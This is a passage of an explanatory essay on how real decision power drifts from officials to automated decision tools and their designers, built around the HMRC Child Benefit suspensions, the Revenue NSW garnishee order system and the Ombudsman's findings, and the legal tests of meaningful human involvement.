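# How control over automated decision tools drifts as staff change and systems are reused

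## What an agency hands over when it adopts a decision tool

Drift of discretion is a gradual change in who or what actually decides individual cases in an organisation, without a matching change in the formal rules on who may decide them. It can occur wherever an agency or company uses software for part of a decision that a law or policy entrusts to people. Such software, called a *decision tool*, makes, recommends or ranks decisions about cases. Agencies often hand over only some of the steps in a decision, so one has to examine each step to see which have moved to the software.

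A benefits office must decide whether to stop paying a family that may have moved abroad. Someone first has to settle what counts as a sign of absence. The office then has to find the claimants who show that sign, look for an innocent explanation, ask the family for evidence, weigh the reply, and stop or continue the payments. Software finds those claimants far faster than any clerk. An official may well still weigh the reply, because a letter from a school or a hospital does not fit into a fixed field. But the office settled what counts as a sign months earlier, and the people who settled it may never open the family's file.

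HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, used this kind of process for Child Benefit, matching claimant data against Home Office airline data to find people who had been out of the country for more than 12 weeks. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, describes a 2024 pilot in which HMRC also searched its payroll tax records for signs that the claimant still had a job in the UK. The payroll check removed 12% of the matches before HMRC opened any enquiry. HMRC dropped this check when it widened the scheme in August 2025. By October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants, and over 8,000 eligible people lost their payments without warning. The National Audit Office's press notice, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, links the higher number of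 wrongful suspensions to the lack of a payroll check.

HMRC has since gone back to separating a data match from the decision on a claim. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* reports a letter in which HMRC's permanent secretary promised that it would no longer suspend a claim at the outset based on travel data and a payroll check alone. Claimants get at least a month to show that they qualify, and a further month before HMRC considers ending the payment.

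### The people and the tools

*Discretion* is the freedom a law or policy leaves an official to choose between outcomes in an individual case. The word also has wider uses. In *Dimensions of Discretion*, Hupe (2013) explored how law and other disciplines treat the concept and found that it has many facets. The narrow sense is useful here because it ties discretion to a particular case and official. *Delegation* is the formal grant of a power to decide from one holder, such as a minister or agency head, to another.

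*Designers* choose a tool's purpose, rules, data and thresholds. They include policy staff, lawyers and vendors as well as programmers. *Operators* use the tool on real cases or approve its output. Whoever at HMRC decided to drop the payroll check was acting as a designer, whatever their job title. That decision affected thousands of families at once, while an operator's mistake usually affects one.

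Designers shape each kind of decision tool in a different way. A rule engine applies conditions that somebody wrote down, such as paying a new amount once a child has turned six. A risk score is a number or a band that estimates how likely something is, such as fraud or a car accident, and it affects nobody until a designer attaches a consequence to a cut-off. A learned model takes its patterns from past cases. Its designers choose the examples and what to predict, and training sets the weights, so a habit of past officials can end up in the model without anyone having written it as a rule.

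The kinds overlap, since a learned model often produces the risk score. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives credit scoring as an example. Its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What is ADM?* (2026), also warns that a system can fall under the legal rules on automated decisions without using artificial intelligence. Even simple tools with rules written by people can be hard to read. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes two Dutch agencies where even IT experts could not isolate the decision rules from the surrounding process, because the applications were old and staff had added to them for years.

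### From street level to system level

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis 2002), a Dutch study, is the best-known account of how computerization shifts officials' discretion. It starts from the political scientist Michael Lipsky's idea that officials who deal directly with the public, whom he called street-level bureaucrats, have so much room in applying the rules that their everyday choices become the policy. It then traces what happened to such officials in two fields, student grants and traffic fines.

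The grants office began as a street-level bureaucracy. Its officials judged whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough, and they often knew the students personally. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could pay for his own education. Officials gave a young woman less than a young man, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes.

The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. Printing decisions from a template required fixed categories of decision, which in turn required a standard way of assessing cases. Once the assessment was standard, the office knew exactly which facts it needed and could collect them on a form. By the early 1980s the officers could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. They were still formally responsible for assessing applications,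 but in practice, Bovens and Zouridis write, they "merely pressed a button". This is the *screen-level bureaucracy*, in which officials still handle cases, but only through a program that has settled most of each case.

In a *system-level bureaucracy*, even that contact disappears from routine cases. Applicants enter their own data, the software issues the decision, and a person looks at the file only if the applicant objects. The remaining staff build the systems, run them, link them to other agencies' systems or answer questions from the public. Discretion has moved to the designers, who must turn vague statutory words into exact instructions. The designers of the student grants system had to do this with travel expenses, and the administrative court rejected their reading of the law.

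Eighteen years later, Zouridis and colleagues found that the pattern had gone further. In 2014 a computer made 77% of the Dutch decisions on new child benefit applications, and computers decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that citizens filed each year. Officials handled the rest, but the software or a data analyst selected those cases, for instance by flagging possible fraud. An official may therefore have complete freedom in deciding the cases they receive without having any say in which ones they get.

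The account is explicitly limited to large "production agencies", the political scientist James Q. Wilson's term for bodies such as tax and social security offices that turn out decisions in bulk. It makes no claims about police, social work, schools or courts, though it notes some of the same trends there. The process also runs more easily where the law has an if/then structure, because a statute that only lists interests for an official to weigh is much harder to program.

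The evidence is mixed even inside those agencies. Zouridis and colleagues report one study of inspectors who behaved strategically to protect their room for judgement, and another, by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that operational staff kept their freedom of choice and that the technology mainly hid it. If technology can hide discretion as well as move it, the presence of many system designers in an agency does not prove that they decide everything.

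There is also a good case for the change. Software that treats like cases alike removes from individual decisions the sort of prejudice seen in the old grants office's sewing rule. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system fully supported them. Most of the errors occurred where the system gave only partial support and civil servants relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggest, in a footnote, that the screen-level office might be the worst of the three from a constitutional point of view. Many agencies describe this same arrangement when they promise to keep a human in charge.

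### What a person needs in order to decide

The person who signs a decision has made it only if they had information, competence, time and the power to depart from the tool's output. If any of these was missing, the signature is a *formal approval*, meaning sign-off by someone who was not in a position to decide otherwise.

Information means the facts of the case, beyond the tool's conclusion. An official who sees only a travel match cannot tell a family that has emigrated from a claimant who still works in Britain. The payroll record can help distinguish them, which is why the order of checks in the HMRC scheme mattered so much. Competence means knowing the law and the subject well enough to form a view, and knowing how the tool works and where it tends to fail.

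Time is the easiest of the four to lose without anyone noticing. In the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most of the employers examined believed that their automated recruitment tools merely supported decisions. The evidence pointed to solely automated decisions in practice, because hiring managers with many applications were unlikely to look at the low scorers. In the ICO's case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers these rejections solely automated, although the manager clicked the button each time. The same manager can therefore decide some cases and only formally approve the tool's result in others.

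An *override* is an operator's decision to depart from the tool's output, and the *override rate* is the share of cases in which this happens. An official may have the legal right to override a tool and still find that the software makes it difficult. In the Dutch systems that Zouridis and colleagues describe, staff who retracted a decision already stored as a code could not delete it. They could only attach a note marking it as wrong, while other agencies' computers kept using the same data.

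Similarly, *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) interprets meaningful involvement as requiring a person who can change the outcome, has the authority and training to do so, and considers the relevant data before the decision takes effect. Occasional spot checks are not enough, since the unchecked cases get no review, and building the system does not count as involvement in its later decisions. The guidance is a draft for consultation and covers only data protection, but it is unusually specific about what a reviewer must be able to do.

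*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a different list of conditions. It holds that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access (roughly, the knowledge the task requires), self-control and fitting intentions. The first two largely overlap with power, information and competence. The other two concern the state of the person, which the four conditions leave out. They are a fair correction, because an official whose agency supplies information, competence, time and power can still decline to make the effort. The four conditions are therefore necessary for a real decision but not sufficient.

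*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other available information contradicts it. It can affect even an operator who meets all four conditions, because the operator can see the contrary evidence and still follow the machine.

### When practice leaves the delegation behind

Drift of discretion is a gap between the formal delegation and what in practice settles the outcome of a case. An outsider can compare the two. In the Dutch grants office of the early 1980s, the law made the officers responsible, but the computer's proposal in effect settled the grant.

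In 1986 a new Student Finance Act laid down the assessment in detail, and form processors replaced the officers. This closed the gap between law and practice by changing the law to match what was already being done. Traffic fines changed more abruptly. In 1990 the Netherlands moved traffic offences from criminal law, which required an individual judgement in each case, to administrative law with fixed penalties, and introduced the computer system at the same time. Bovens and Zouridis worry about the rigidity of this arrangement, but the power passed to software openly and by law, so the change was not drift.

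Drift is harder to catch because the steps are small and each can look properly authorised. Bovens and Zouridis call the Dutch transformation "insidious" because ministers and managers approved the changes in regulations and the spending on computers, but there was never an explicit debate about whether the whole was desirable. Control can also shift at levels above the operators. Zouridis and colleagues describe a small group of developers at the Dutch fines collection agency who have no formal authority to decide anything, but in effect steer much of the software's development because management agrees to the changes they propose. Staff turnover, new laws and new uses for old tools (*function creep*) can all widen this gap between formal authority and actual control while the delegation stays the same.

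Discretion can also drift from the tool back to staff. Suppose an agency's policy makes the tool's result final. An operator who thinks a result is unjust can still change the inputs until the result seems right to them. Zouridis and colleagues mention this manipulation of inputs as part of the discretion that screen-level officials had left. The file then shows an automated outcome, although a person chose it. The override rate in that office would be zero, as it would be in an office where nobody reads the cases or one where the tool happens to be right every time. The rate alone therefore cannot show whether discretion has drifted, or in which direction.

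This differs from what engineers call *model drift*, which is a fall in a model's accuracy because the data have changed. A model that learned to recognise emigration from the travel habits of ten years ago will make more mistakes as more people spend long periods working abroad and then come home, even if every official reviews its output as carefully as before. A model can also stay accurate while its reviewers stop reviewing. Engineers find model drift by comparing predictions with what turned out to be true, and they can often repair it by retraining on newer data, but retraining doesn't settle who is making the decision.

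## How a legal power to decide moves from officials into software

Revenue NSW, the tax and debt agency of the Australian state of New South Wales, can take an unpaid fine from a person's bank account through a *garnishee order*, which requires whoever holds a debtor's money, usually a bank, to pay it to the creditor. Only a court could once issue these orders. Since 1998, the state's Fines Act has also given that power to the head of the agency, the Commissioner, who may delegate it to any public servant. The legal power stayed the same while software took over the work of issuing orders. *Revenue NSW* (2024), a report to the state parliament by the NSW Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, determines for each version of the software whether a person was still making the decision.

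### The choice the law left to an official

The Fines Act leaves fairly little room for choice. An official can take money from a debtor's bank account only after at least three notices have gone unanswered and suspending the person's driving licence or vehicle registration has failed or isn't possible. At that point enforcement "is to be taken" by garnishee order, seizure of property or a charge on land. The Commissioner "may" make a garnishee order, but "only if satisfied" that the Act authorises enforcement against that person. Someone therefore has to decide whether the conditions hold and which method to use. The Commissioner can also write off a debt, or give more time to a debtor who applies for it.

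The minister who presented the bill in 1996 did not mention garnishee orders, and the NSW Ombudsman found no mention of them in the debate that followed. The minister spoke of licence suspensions and then property seizure, with the agency assessing each matter before it issued a warrant.

### From 6,905 orders to 1.5 million

Staff at first issued garnishee orders by hand, including 6,905 in the financial year 2010-11. From about 2013, after a successful pilot, Revenue NSW sent the orders to banks electronically and increased the number as the banks became able to handle more. In 2017-18 it issued 1,517,748, about 220 times as many as seven years before.

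Those figures count orders, and an order often recovered nothing. Revenue NSW frequently didn't know where a debtor banked, so it tried one large bank after another. The more than 1.6 million orders of 2018-19 concerned 237,548 people, according to the NSW Ombudsman's *Annexure A* (2021), which contains a statement of facts that Revenue NSW agreed to. In *Statement from Revenue CEO Scott Johnston*, the agency's head called press reports of the growth misleading because only 32,000 of those orders, about 2%, had recovered any money. He also rejected comparisons with "robodebt", the federal scheme that sent welfare recipients demands for debts calculated from flawed data matching, since the people in his system did owe their fines. Both points matter for judging the harm, but they don't affect the question of who made the orders. The law required an official to be satisfied before each order,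 including the 98% that recovered nothing.

The process was harming debtors before full automation began in January 2016. Complaints to the NSW Ombudsman that called for action rose from 38 in 2011-12 to 220 in 2014-15. Some people found out at a supermarket checkout that their account was empty, and Revenue NSW offered a standard $100 refund so that they could buy food. The harm came from the volume of orders and the lack of a protected minimum bank balance, so a clerk approving each order under the same rules might have emptied the same accounts.

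### Full automation and the people who wrote the rules

The system that started in January 2016 had two main parts, a database of fines and debtors' details and a rule engine called the Debt Profile Report. Every day, the engine went through the database and chose the next action for each debtor, using more than 120 pieces of data about a person and more than 130 rules. Some rules came from the statute, such as the time that must pass after a fine, and others came from the agency, such as leaving out anyone who had been in contact during the previous 14 days. The engine also estimated how likely each method was to succeed, based on the results of past enforcement against similar debtors. It then placed people in a queue, and each night the system sent the four largest banks a file with thousands of names.

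No official considered or approved any of these orders. Staff could still step in earlier, such as when the database could not match a fine to a person. Revenue NSW could add up to $170 in enforcement fees to a debt and collect them without any staff member having looked at the matter.

The choice between debt recovery methods had moved from officials into the order of the software's rules. Programmers had set the software to prefer garnishee orders to the large banks, because these were very cheap and tended to work. In 2019-20 the agency attempted 1,069,597 bank garnishee orders, compared with 12,826 property seizure orders and about 100 charges on land. Specialists in the business areas wrote the rules, analysts turned them into instructions, programmers coded them and an executive director approved them. According to the agreed statement of facts in the NSW Ombudsman's annexure, there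 was "no formal delegation for these business rules". The delegations covered making an order, but in practice the people responsible for the rules had decided at an earlier stage which debtors would face one.

### Two improvements that left the decision where it was

In August 2016 Revenue NSW began telling banks to leave a minimum amount, at first $447.70, in every account. Parliament later put a minimum into law. In September 2018 the agency added a machine learning model to find people likely to be vulnerable, for example through illness, homelessness or severe poverty, and keep them out of the garnishee queue.

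The model learned from about 60,000 customers, out of some 4 million, whom staff had already identified as vulnerable. It used facts such as age, earlier payment plans, time in prison and whether the person's address was in public housing to produce a percentage score. A score of 51% or more classed someone as vulnerable, but the rule engine held back garnishee orders from 35%. In November 2018 this kept about 2,800 people, with debts of up to $27 million, out of the queue. Revenue NSW also had commercial reasons for holding back these orders, having found that orders against vulnerable people recovered less and led to more refund requests.

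Revenue NSW reported that the model was 96% accurate, measured against what its own staff would have concluded. The figure therefore measures agreement with past practice and may not account for people whose hardship staff had never recognised. It is also hard to interpret. If it is the share of all customers the model classified correctly, a model that flagged nobody would score about 98.5% on the full database, because so few people in it were recorded as vulnerable. The Ombudsman did not investigate the model's design.

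Complaints fell to 40 in 2018-19, and requests for refunds fell from 1,963 in 2015-16 to 557. The minimum balance and the model probably account for much of the decline. They made the orders less harsh, but the engine still issued them without an official. A designer also made another decision about thousands of people in advance by choosing 35% as the cut-off.

### The approval step of March 2019

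In December 2018 the Ombudsman formally suggested that Revenue NSW get outside legal advice on whether the Fines Act allowed the automation. The agency did not get the advice, and instead put a person at the end of the process in March 2019. It took the view that this change made the advice unnecessary.

Each day the rule engine now produced a summary report on everyone it had selected, with a spreadsheet of raw data attached. An official with authority delegated by the Commissioner reviewed the report before the file went to the banks. The report for 23 March 2020 covered 7,386 people. It used traffic lights to show whether everyone on the list met eleven required conditions, such as being between 18 and 70, and whether anyone met any of sixteen disqualifying ones, such as being dead, bankrupt or in custody. If all the lights were green, the official approved the whole batch.

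The lights should all have been green, because the engine had applied the same conditions when it chose the names. A red light could appear only if the code contained an error or the report's conditions differed from the engine's. When one appeared, staff took that debtor off the list for a manual review and approved the rest. On the sample day one light was red, for a company that belonged in a different process. This is a sensible test of whether the software is following its rules, but it gives an official no reason to doubt those rules and cannot reveal anything about a debtor that they ignore.

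Of the four things a person needs in order to decide, the approval step most clearly lacked information. The official saw that a list had passed its checks, but the report did not mention the legal condition the official had to be satisfied of until May 2021, and did not explain what each green light meant until March 2022. The official also lacked time to review each person. Even at one second per person, the list of 23 March would have taken just over two hours. The other two are harder to judge. Revenue NSW maintained that the approving officials had suitable rank and training and understood both the Act and the report, and the Ombudsman had no direct evidence to the contrary. The officials could also formally withhold approval, though the only response the procedure described to a page of green lights was to approve.

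The Act required enforcement, so the official arguably had little to consider in deciding whether to enforce. That argument is weaker for the choice of method, which the engine had also determined.

### What the Ombudsman found for each period

From March 2018, Revenue NSW also used the garnishee system to collect other debts to the state, such as ambulance bills and taxi authorisation fees, under the new State Debt Recovery Act. Under the Act, recovery action "is authorised" once an order has gone unpaid, and the agency "may" make a garnishee order. The official therefore had a wider choice than with fines, including the choice to do nothing, but the same software issued the orders. Revenue NSW stopped using the system for these debts in March 2020 and later went back to a manual process. It declined the Ombudsman's suggestion to ask the state's Solicitor General, a senior legal adviser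 to the government, whether the earlier orders had been lawful.

The NSW Ombudsman reached separate findings for the two kinds of debt:

| Period | Human role | Unpaid fines | Other State debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to March 2019 | None when the order issued | Contrary to law | Contrary to law (from March 2018) |
| March 2019 to March 2022 | An official approved a batch from a summary report | Wrong, because the system was defective; no finding on whether the orders were unlawful | Wrong, because of an unacceptable risk of unlawfulness (until March 2020) |
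| From March 2022 | An official approved a batch from a fuller report and ticked a box | No adverse finding | System not in use for these debts |

The Act required an official to be satisfied, and the Ombudsman found that in the years without a human, no official had been. The middle period, when officials approved decisions in batches, was harder to judge. Revenue NSW argued that a bad report does not make a decision unlawful, because an official can think properly when given a bad report or fail to think when given a good one. The Ombudsman accepted this. Without testimony from the officials who had approved the batches, he could not say whether they had reasoned or simply clicked. He therefore faulted the system for not giving them a clear and complete basis for deciding and for not keeping a full record that they had decided.

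For three years, nobody outside the agency could establish whether the people with the legal power to decide had used it. The affected period was somewhat shorter than the dates imply, because Revenue NSW suspended all or most of the system for long stretches between March 2020 and May 2022.

### Lawyers who disagreed about the same tick box

The Ombudsman obtained his own advice in October 2020 from two barristers, James Emmett SC and Myles Pulsford. They considered the system unlawful up to March 2019. They thought the new approval step fixed one defect, because a person who could hold the power now approved every order. But they saw no evidence that this person formed the view the Act required, or did more than follow the lights the system displayed. Splitting the output into 27 lights did not help if the official approved an order because the lights were green, without any reasoning of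 their own.

In May 2021, Revenue NSW added five more lights to the report, including one for whether seizing property was preferable, and statements that the legal conditions were met. In early 2022, the Crown Solicitor's Office, which advises state agencies, suggested further changes. Revenue NSW explained each light in words and had the official tick a box to confirm that they had read and understood the report and were satisfied as the Act required. The Crown Solicitor's lawyer thought this would probably reduce the legal risk, but would not call the process immune from challenge.

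Emmett wrote two further opinions. In September 2022, after a court had interpreted similar words in another statute, he came to prefer the view that "is to be taken" leaves an official some freedom not to enforce, though he admitted real doubt. In May 2023, he and Erin O'Connor Jardine concluded that the process still did not comply. The report now set out a proper basis for an order, but nothing showed that the official understood the limits of the information or had made up their own mind about whether the order was appropriate.

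Revenue NSW suspended the system and sought advice from the Solicitor General, Michael Sexton SC, who advised with Zelie Heger in August 2023 that the version in use since May 2022 complies with the Fines Act. In their view, the Act requires less of the official, who has no general freedom to refrain from enforcement and need not consider property seizure or a land charge in each case. They considered the ticked box initial evidence that the official had gone through the required reasoning, and anyone who disputed this would have to prove otherwise.

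The lawyers agreed that an official must engage in a real mental process and may not treat the machine's output as conclusive. They also agreed that an official may decide many cases of this type together, because the people in a batch can be alike in every respect that the Act makes relevant. But the Solicitor General warned that a court might find it artificial to claim that one person had thought about thousands of debtors at once.

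The NSW Ombudsman accepted the view of the Solicitor General, Sexton, for the purpose of his findings. Both sides had reasonable arguments, an agency may normally rely on its Solicitor General, and Sexton had seen Emmett's reasoning, while Emmett had not seen Sexton's. No court has settled the question.

The Ombudsman did object to the Solicitor General's relying partly on the high volume of decisions, which would make individual assessment a heavy burden. He pointed out that technology had produced this volume long after Parliament passed the Act, so it would be circular to use it as evidence of what Parliament had wanted. This objection deserves more weight than he gave it. If software can multiply decisions two hundredfold, and the new number then justifies reading the law as requiring less thought about each one, an agency can reduce what it owes people by automating. The wording of the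 Act, which makes enforcement mandatory, better supports the Solicitor General's conclusion.

The tick box is the weakest part of the 2022 version because an official can tick it without opening the report. It improves the record but doesn't make the official any more likely to actually make a decision. The explanations beside the lights are more useful, since officials can learn from them what they are approving. In 2024 the NSW Government committed to all of the Ombudsman's recommendations, which include flagging relevant submissions from debtors so that an official reads them before making an order.

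### Did a person decide? Fettering and unlawful delegation

Different bodies of law have their own tests of whether a person made a decision, and the approval step as it stood in March 2019 is a useful case for applying them. This analysis is not a legal ruling, and the European and British rules do not apply in New South Wales.

Under administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers, the official named in a statute must use the power personally or through someone the law allows to act for them. If anyone else in effect makes the decision, that is unlawful delegation. The Fines Act allows delegation only to people in the public service, which excludes a rule engine. Some statutes treat a computer's output as an official's decision, but the Fines Act does not. The 2019 step meets the requirement in form, assuming the approving official held a valid delegation, but meets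 it in substance only if the official did more than forward the engine's choice.

*Fettering* means treating a rule, or someone else's output, as conclusive where the law requires an official to consider the case. Agencies may adopt policies, and should, because otherwise two officials would treat the same debtor differently. Emmett and Pulsford based the limit on such policies on *Drake (No 2)*, a 1979 Australian deportation case. The judge held that a lawful policy must leave the decision-maker free to consider each person's circumstances. Emmett and Pulsford warned against applying that standard unchanged to fines, where the statute leaves much less to decide. They thought Revenue NSW could lawfully have a policy that a garnishee order would ordinarily be appropriate for debtors who already faced mandatory enforcement.

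The policy behind the lights was therefore probably acceptable, and the legal risk lay in how officials used them. *Algorithmic decision-making and the control problem* (2019), a set of conference slides, quotes a warning from Oswald (2018) that staff who rely unthinkingly on an algorithm may fetter the agency's discretion, or unlawfully delegate it if the algorithm comes from outside. If officials at Revenue NSW approved every green batch as a matter of course, they were fettering their discretion. The procedure made this easy to do, but the Ombudsman had no evidence of what the officials did in practice.

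### Pintarich and the need for a mental process

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered whether an official letter contained a decision. The tax office had used a computer template to produce the letter, which appeared to tell a taxpayer that a lump sum would clear his debt, including interest. He paid it, but the tax office later claimed further interest. The majority held that it could, because no official had ever reached a conclusion about waiving the interest. Emmett and Pulsford, in the NSW Ombudsman's annexure, cite two judges as accepting that a decision generally involves reaching a conclusion through a mental process. The third judge dissented, and thought that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to how agencies now work.

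On the majority's approach, the orders of 2016 to 2019 were hardly decisions, but the 2019 step could satisfy the test quite easily. An official who read the summary, understood the legal condition and concluded that enforcement was authorised would have gone through a mental process, even if it took five minutes and covered 7,386 people, whereas one who just saw green and clicked would not have. An outsider has almost no way of finding out which of these happened.

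It can also hurt the people it might be expected to protect. Pintarich lost because a machine had written his letter. A debtor in New South Wales who won on the same reasoning would gain little, since, as the NSW Ombudsman noted, they would still owe the fine and Revenue NSW could still collect it. Few people are therefore likely to go to court.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, approaches the question from the side of the affected person. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. (The EU's AI Act places separate duties of human oversight on certain systems.)

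SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored a woman whom a lender then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when choosing whether to give credit. Otherwise the agency could deny having made the decision, the lender could not explain how the score was calculated, and the applicant could not hold either of them to Article 22 of the GDPR.

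Under this reasoning, the official's state of mind at Revenue NSW matters much less. The engine's selection nearly always determined who faced an order, so it would probably count as the decision, even if an official approved the batch afterwards. The exception for automation authorised by law would not apply, because the Fines Act does not expressly authorise any. The comparison is imperfect, though, because SCHUFA sold a probability about a person to a separate company, while most of the garnishee rules checked plain facts within one agency. The estimates of vulnerability and likely success are closer to what the Court considered.

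### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

Under the ICO's draft guidance, the British test of meaningful human involvement depends on the reviewer's authority, training, timing and use of the relevant data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the result.

The 2019 step does well on timing and, on paper, on authority, because the official saw the batch before the banks did and could hold it back. It very probably fails on the data, because the official looked at a summary of the list and consulted almost none of the individual files. The ICO regards even a recruiter's glance at a low-scoring candidate as insufficient, and that is more attention than most debtors got. The argument that the statute left nothing to weigh might persuade an Australian court that the reasoning was adequate, but it is weak under the British test,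 which is whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, however easy the decision was.

Failing that test would not by itself make the orders unlawful in Britain. The 2025 Act allows most solely automated decisions as long as the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the result. It sets tighter limits on decisions that involve sensitive data such as health records. Revenue NSW accepted requests for refunds, but it gave debtors no specific notice before a garnishee order and no notice or reasons afterwards, so people typically learned of an order when they saw that money had gone from their account.

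## How staff come to defer to a tool, or to work around it

Staff who can override a tool's output may gradually stop doing so, which moves the real decision towards the tool and its designers. They may instead stop looking at the tool, or learn which facts to enter to get the result they want, which moves the decision back to them. Both can happen in the same office, and sometimes in the same person.

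Revenue NSW's approval step, with its page of green lights, encouraged staff to defer to the tool from the first day. Elsewhere the habit can take longer to form, and it forms more readily when the tool is reliable.

### Why a reliable tool is hard to supervise

The *control problem* is the tendency of people who supervise a dependable machine to become complacent, rely on it too much or hesitate to contradict it. Researchers first studied it in pilots, ships' crews, drivers and industrial plant operators. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the irony that engineers automate a decision because a machine can make it faster and with more facts than a person can, and then ask a person to check the machine.

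A person checking a tool's output cannot repeat its work and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a screen where little happens for more than about half an hour. People who supervise a task instead of doing it also lose the skill to do it. Trust probably matters most for drift, because it grows with use. After a long run of correct outputs, people assume the next one will be correct too and turn to their other work. They stay much more alert when the tool often fails.

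An improvement in a tool can therefore make the final decisions worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool gets 10 cases in 100 wrong and a wary official catches eight of them, so two wrong decisions go out. The tool is then improved and gets only four cases wrong, but the official now trusts it and catches just one, so three wrong decisions go out. If the tool erred only once in 10,000 cases, it would hardly matter whether anyone was checking. The danger is greatest when a tool is accurate enough that people trust it but still makes enough mistakes to need checking.

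Experts seem about as likely as novices to defer to a tool, and training does little to prevent it. But most of the evidence comes from people watching a machine in real time, which is different from a caseworker reading a file and then looking at a score. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, objects that many studies assume without evidence that judges, police officers and government workers will follow predictive tools uncritically. Research in courts and welfare offices has found many people who don't.

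### What it costs to disagree

An official who accepts a tool's output usually has nothing more to do. One who overrides it may have to find time in a full day to write down a reason, and will have to explain the override if the case goes badly. If they accept a wrong output, they can at least say they followed the tool. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, warn that where workloads are heavy and the stakes are high, any such tool can become a "safe default" that takes accountability away from the workers.

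A low risk score can protect judges, who face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have reoffended. Several judges in the US state of Virginia told two economists, Stevenson and Doleac (2019, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*), that they felt more comfortable giving a lenient sentence when they could cite a low score as a second opinion. This may explain why sentencing became more lenient after Virginia introduced a risk score for sex offenders in 2001, even though the score could only raise the upper end of the recommended sentence. The share of people convicted of rape who went to jail or prison fell by about five percentage points, and sentences became roughly 24% shorter. Judges were harsher on people with high scores, but apparently took the lack of a high score as cover for leniency. This explanation is unproven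 but plausible, and it fits the fact that the score only ranked offenders and did not estimate how likely anyone was to reoffend.

Officials can also defer to a tool that is formally only advisory. From 2014 to 2019, a program in Poland's public employment offices advised caseworkers on which of three groups to place an unemployed person in, and the group affected the person's obligations and access to job schemes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, explain that this gave the labour ministry a way to influence whom the local offices helped. The offices had not answered to the ministry since 2000, so it could not instruct them directly, but it could propose laws and develop their software.

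Before the reform, staff had wide discretion. In 2011 fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people got any help from a job scheme, and about 90% of the unemployed belonged to a group with legal priority, so the law did little to limit whom staff could choose. The ministry then shaped the profiling algorithm, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that it departed from the law in ways that amounted to political choices. An overworked caseworker who accepted the suggested group was in effect deferring to a ministry that had no direct authority over the office. How much power actually moved depends on how often caseworkers accepted the suggestion, which can't be judged from the label "advisory". A later government withdrew the system after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled on procedural grounds that it violated data protection standards.

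Managers can make it much harder for staff to disagree with a tool by setting a target. UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, has a tool, nH Predict, that projects how many days of care a patient will need after a hospital stay. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* relays a claim by the health news site STAT, based on internal documents, that managers set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. If the goal applied to each patient, a projection of 20 days left less than five hours of leeway. If it applied to an average, staff who extended one patient's stay would have had to shorten someone else's to meet it. Either way, employees would have had to answer for disagreeing with the tool, regardless of what the patient needed.

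The company rejects the accusation. In *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, Becker's quotes a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business behind the tool, as saying that the company does not use it to make coverage decisions. The spokesperson said the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage depends on the federal criteria and the terms of the member's plan. The reported target and the company's reply could both be accurate, because staff could apply the federal criteria in every case while a target discouraged them from reaching an answer that differed from the projection.

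The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in 2023. A federal court in Minnesota dismissed several claims in February 2025 but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. In March 2026 it ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, granting at least part of the families' request in six of seven categories, as Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) still calls the case a "putative class action", which means the families want to sue on behalf of everyone affected but the court has not yet agreed. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that on 17 August 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether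 UnitedHealth could add a late defence concerning premiums. The court had not yet decided whether staff were free to depart from the projection.

### When ignoring the tool costs nothing

Virginia also built a tool for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who had no violent record. When the state abolished parole in 1994, it set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and its sentencing commission designed a points score to find the lowest-risk quarter. From July 2002, a probation officer or prosecutor filled in a worksheet with facts such as age, sex, employment and criminal record. If the person scored below a cut-off, a ticked box on the cover page recommended an alternative punishment to the judge.

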